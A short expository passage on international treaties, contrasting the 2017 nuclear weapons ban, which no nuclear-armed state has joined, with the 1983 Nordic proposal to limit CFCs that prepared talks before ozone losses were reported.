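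A treaty without the leading powers may achieve little. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Smaller countries had more success with the ozone layer. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed international limits on CFCs in 1983, when most large producers were still opposed. Their draft failed, but because of it governments were already discussing specific limits when scientists reported ozone losses over Antarctica two years later.
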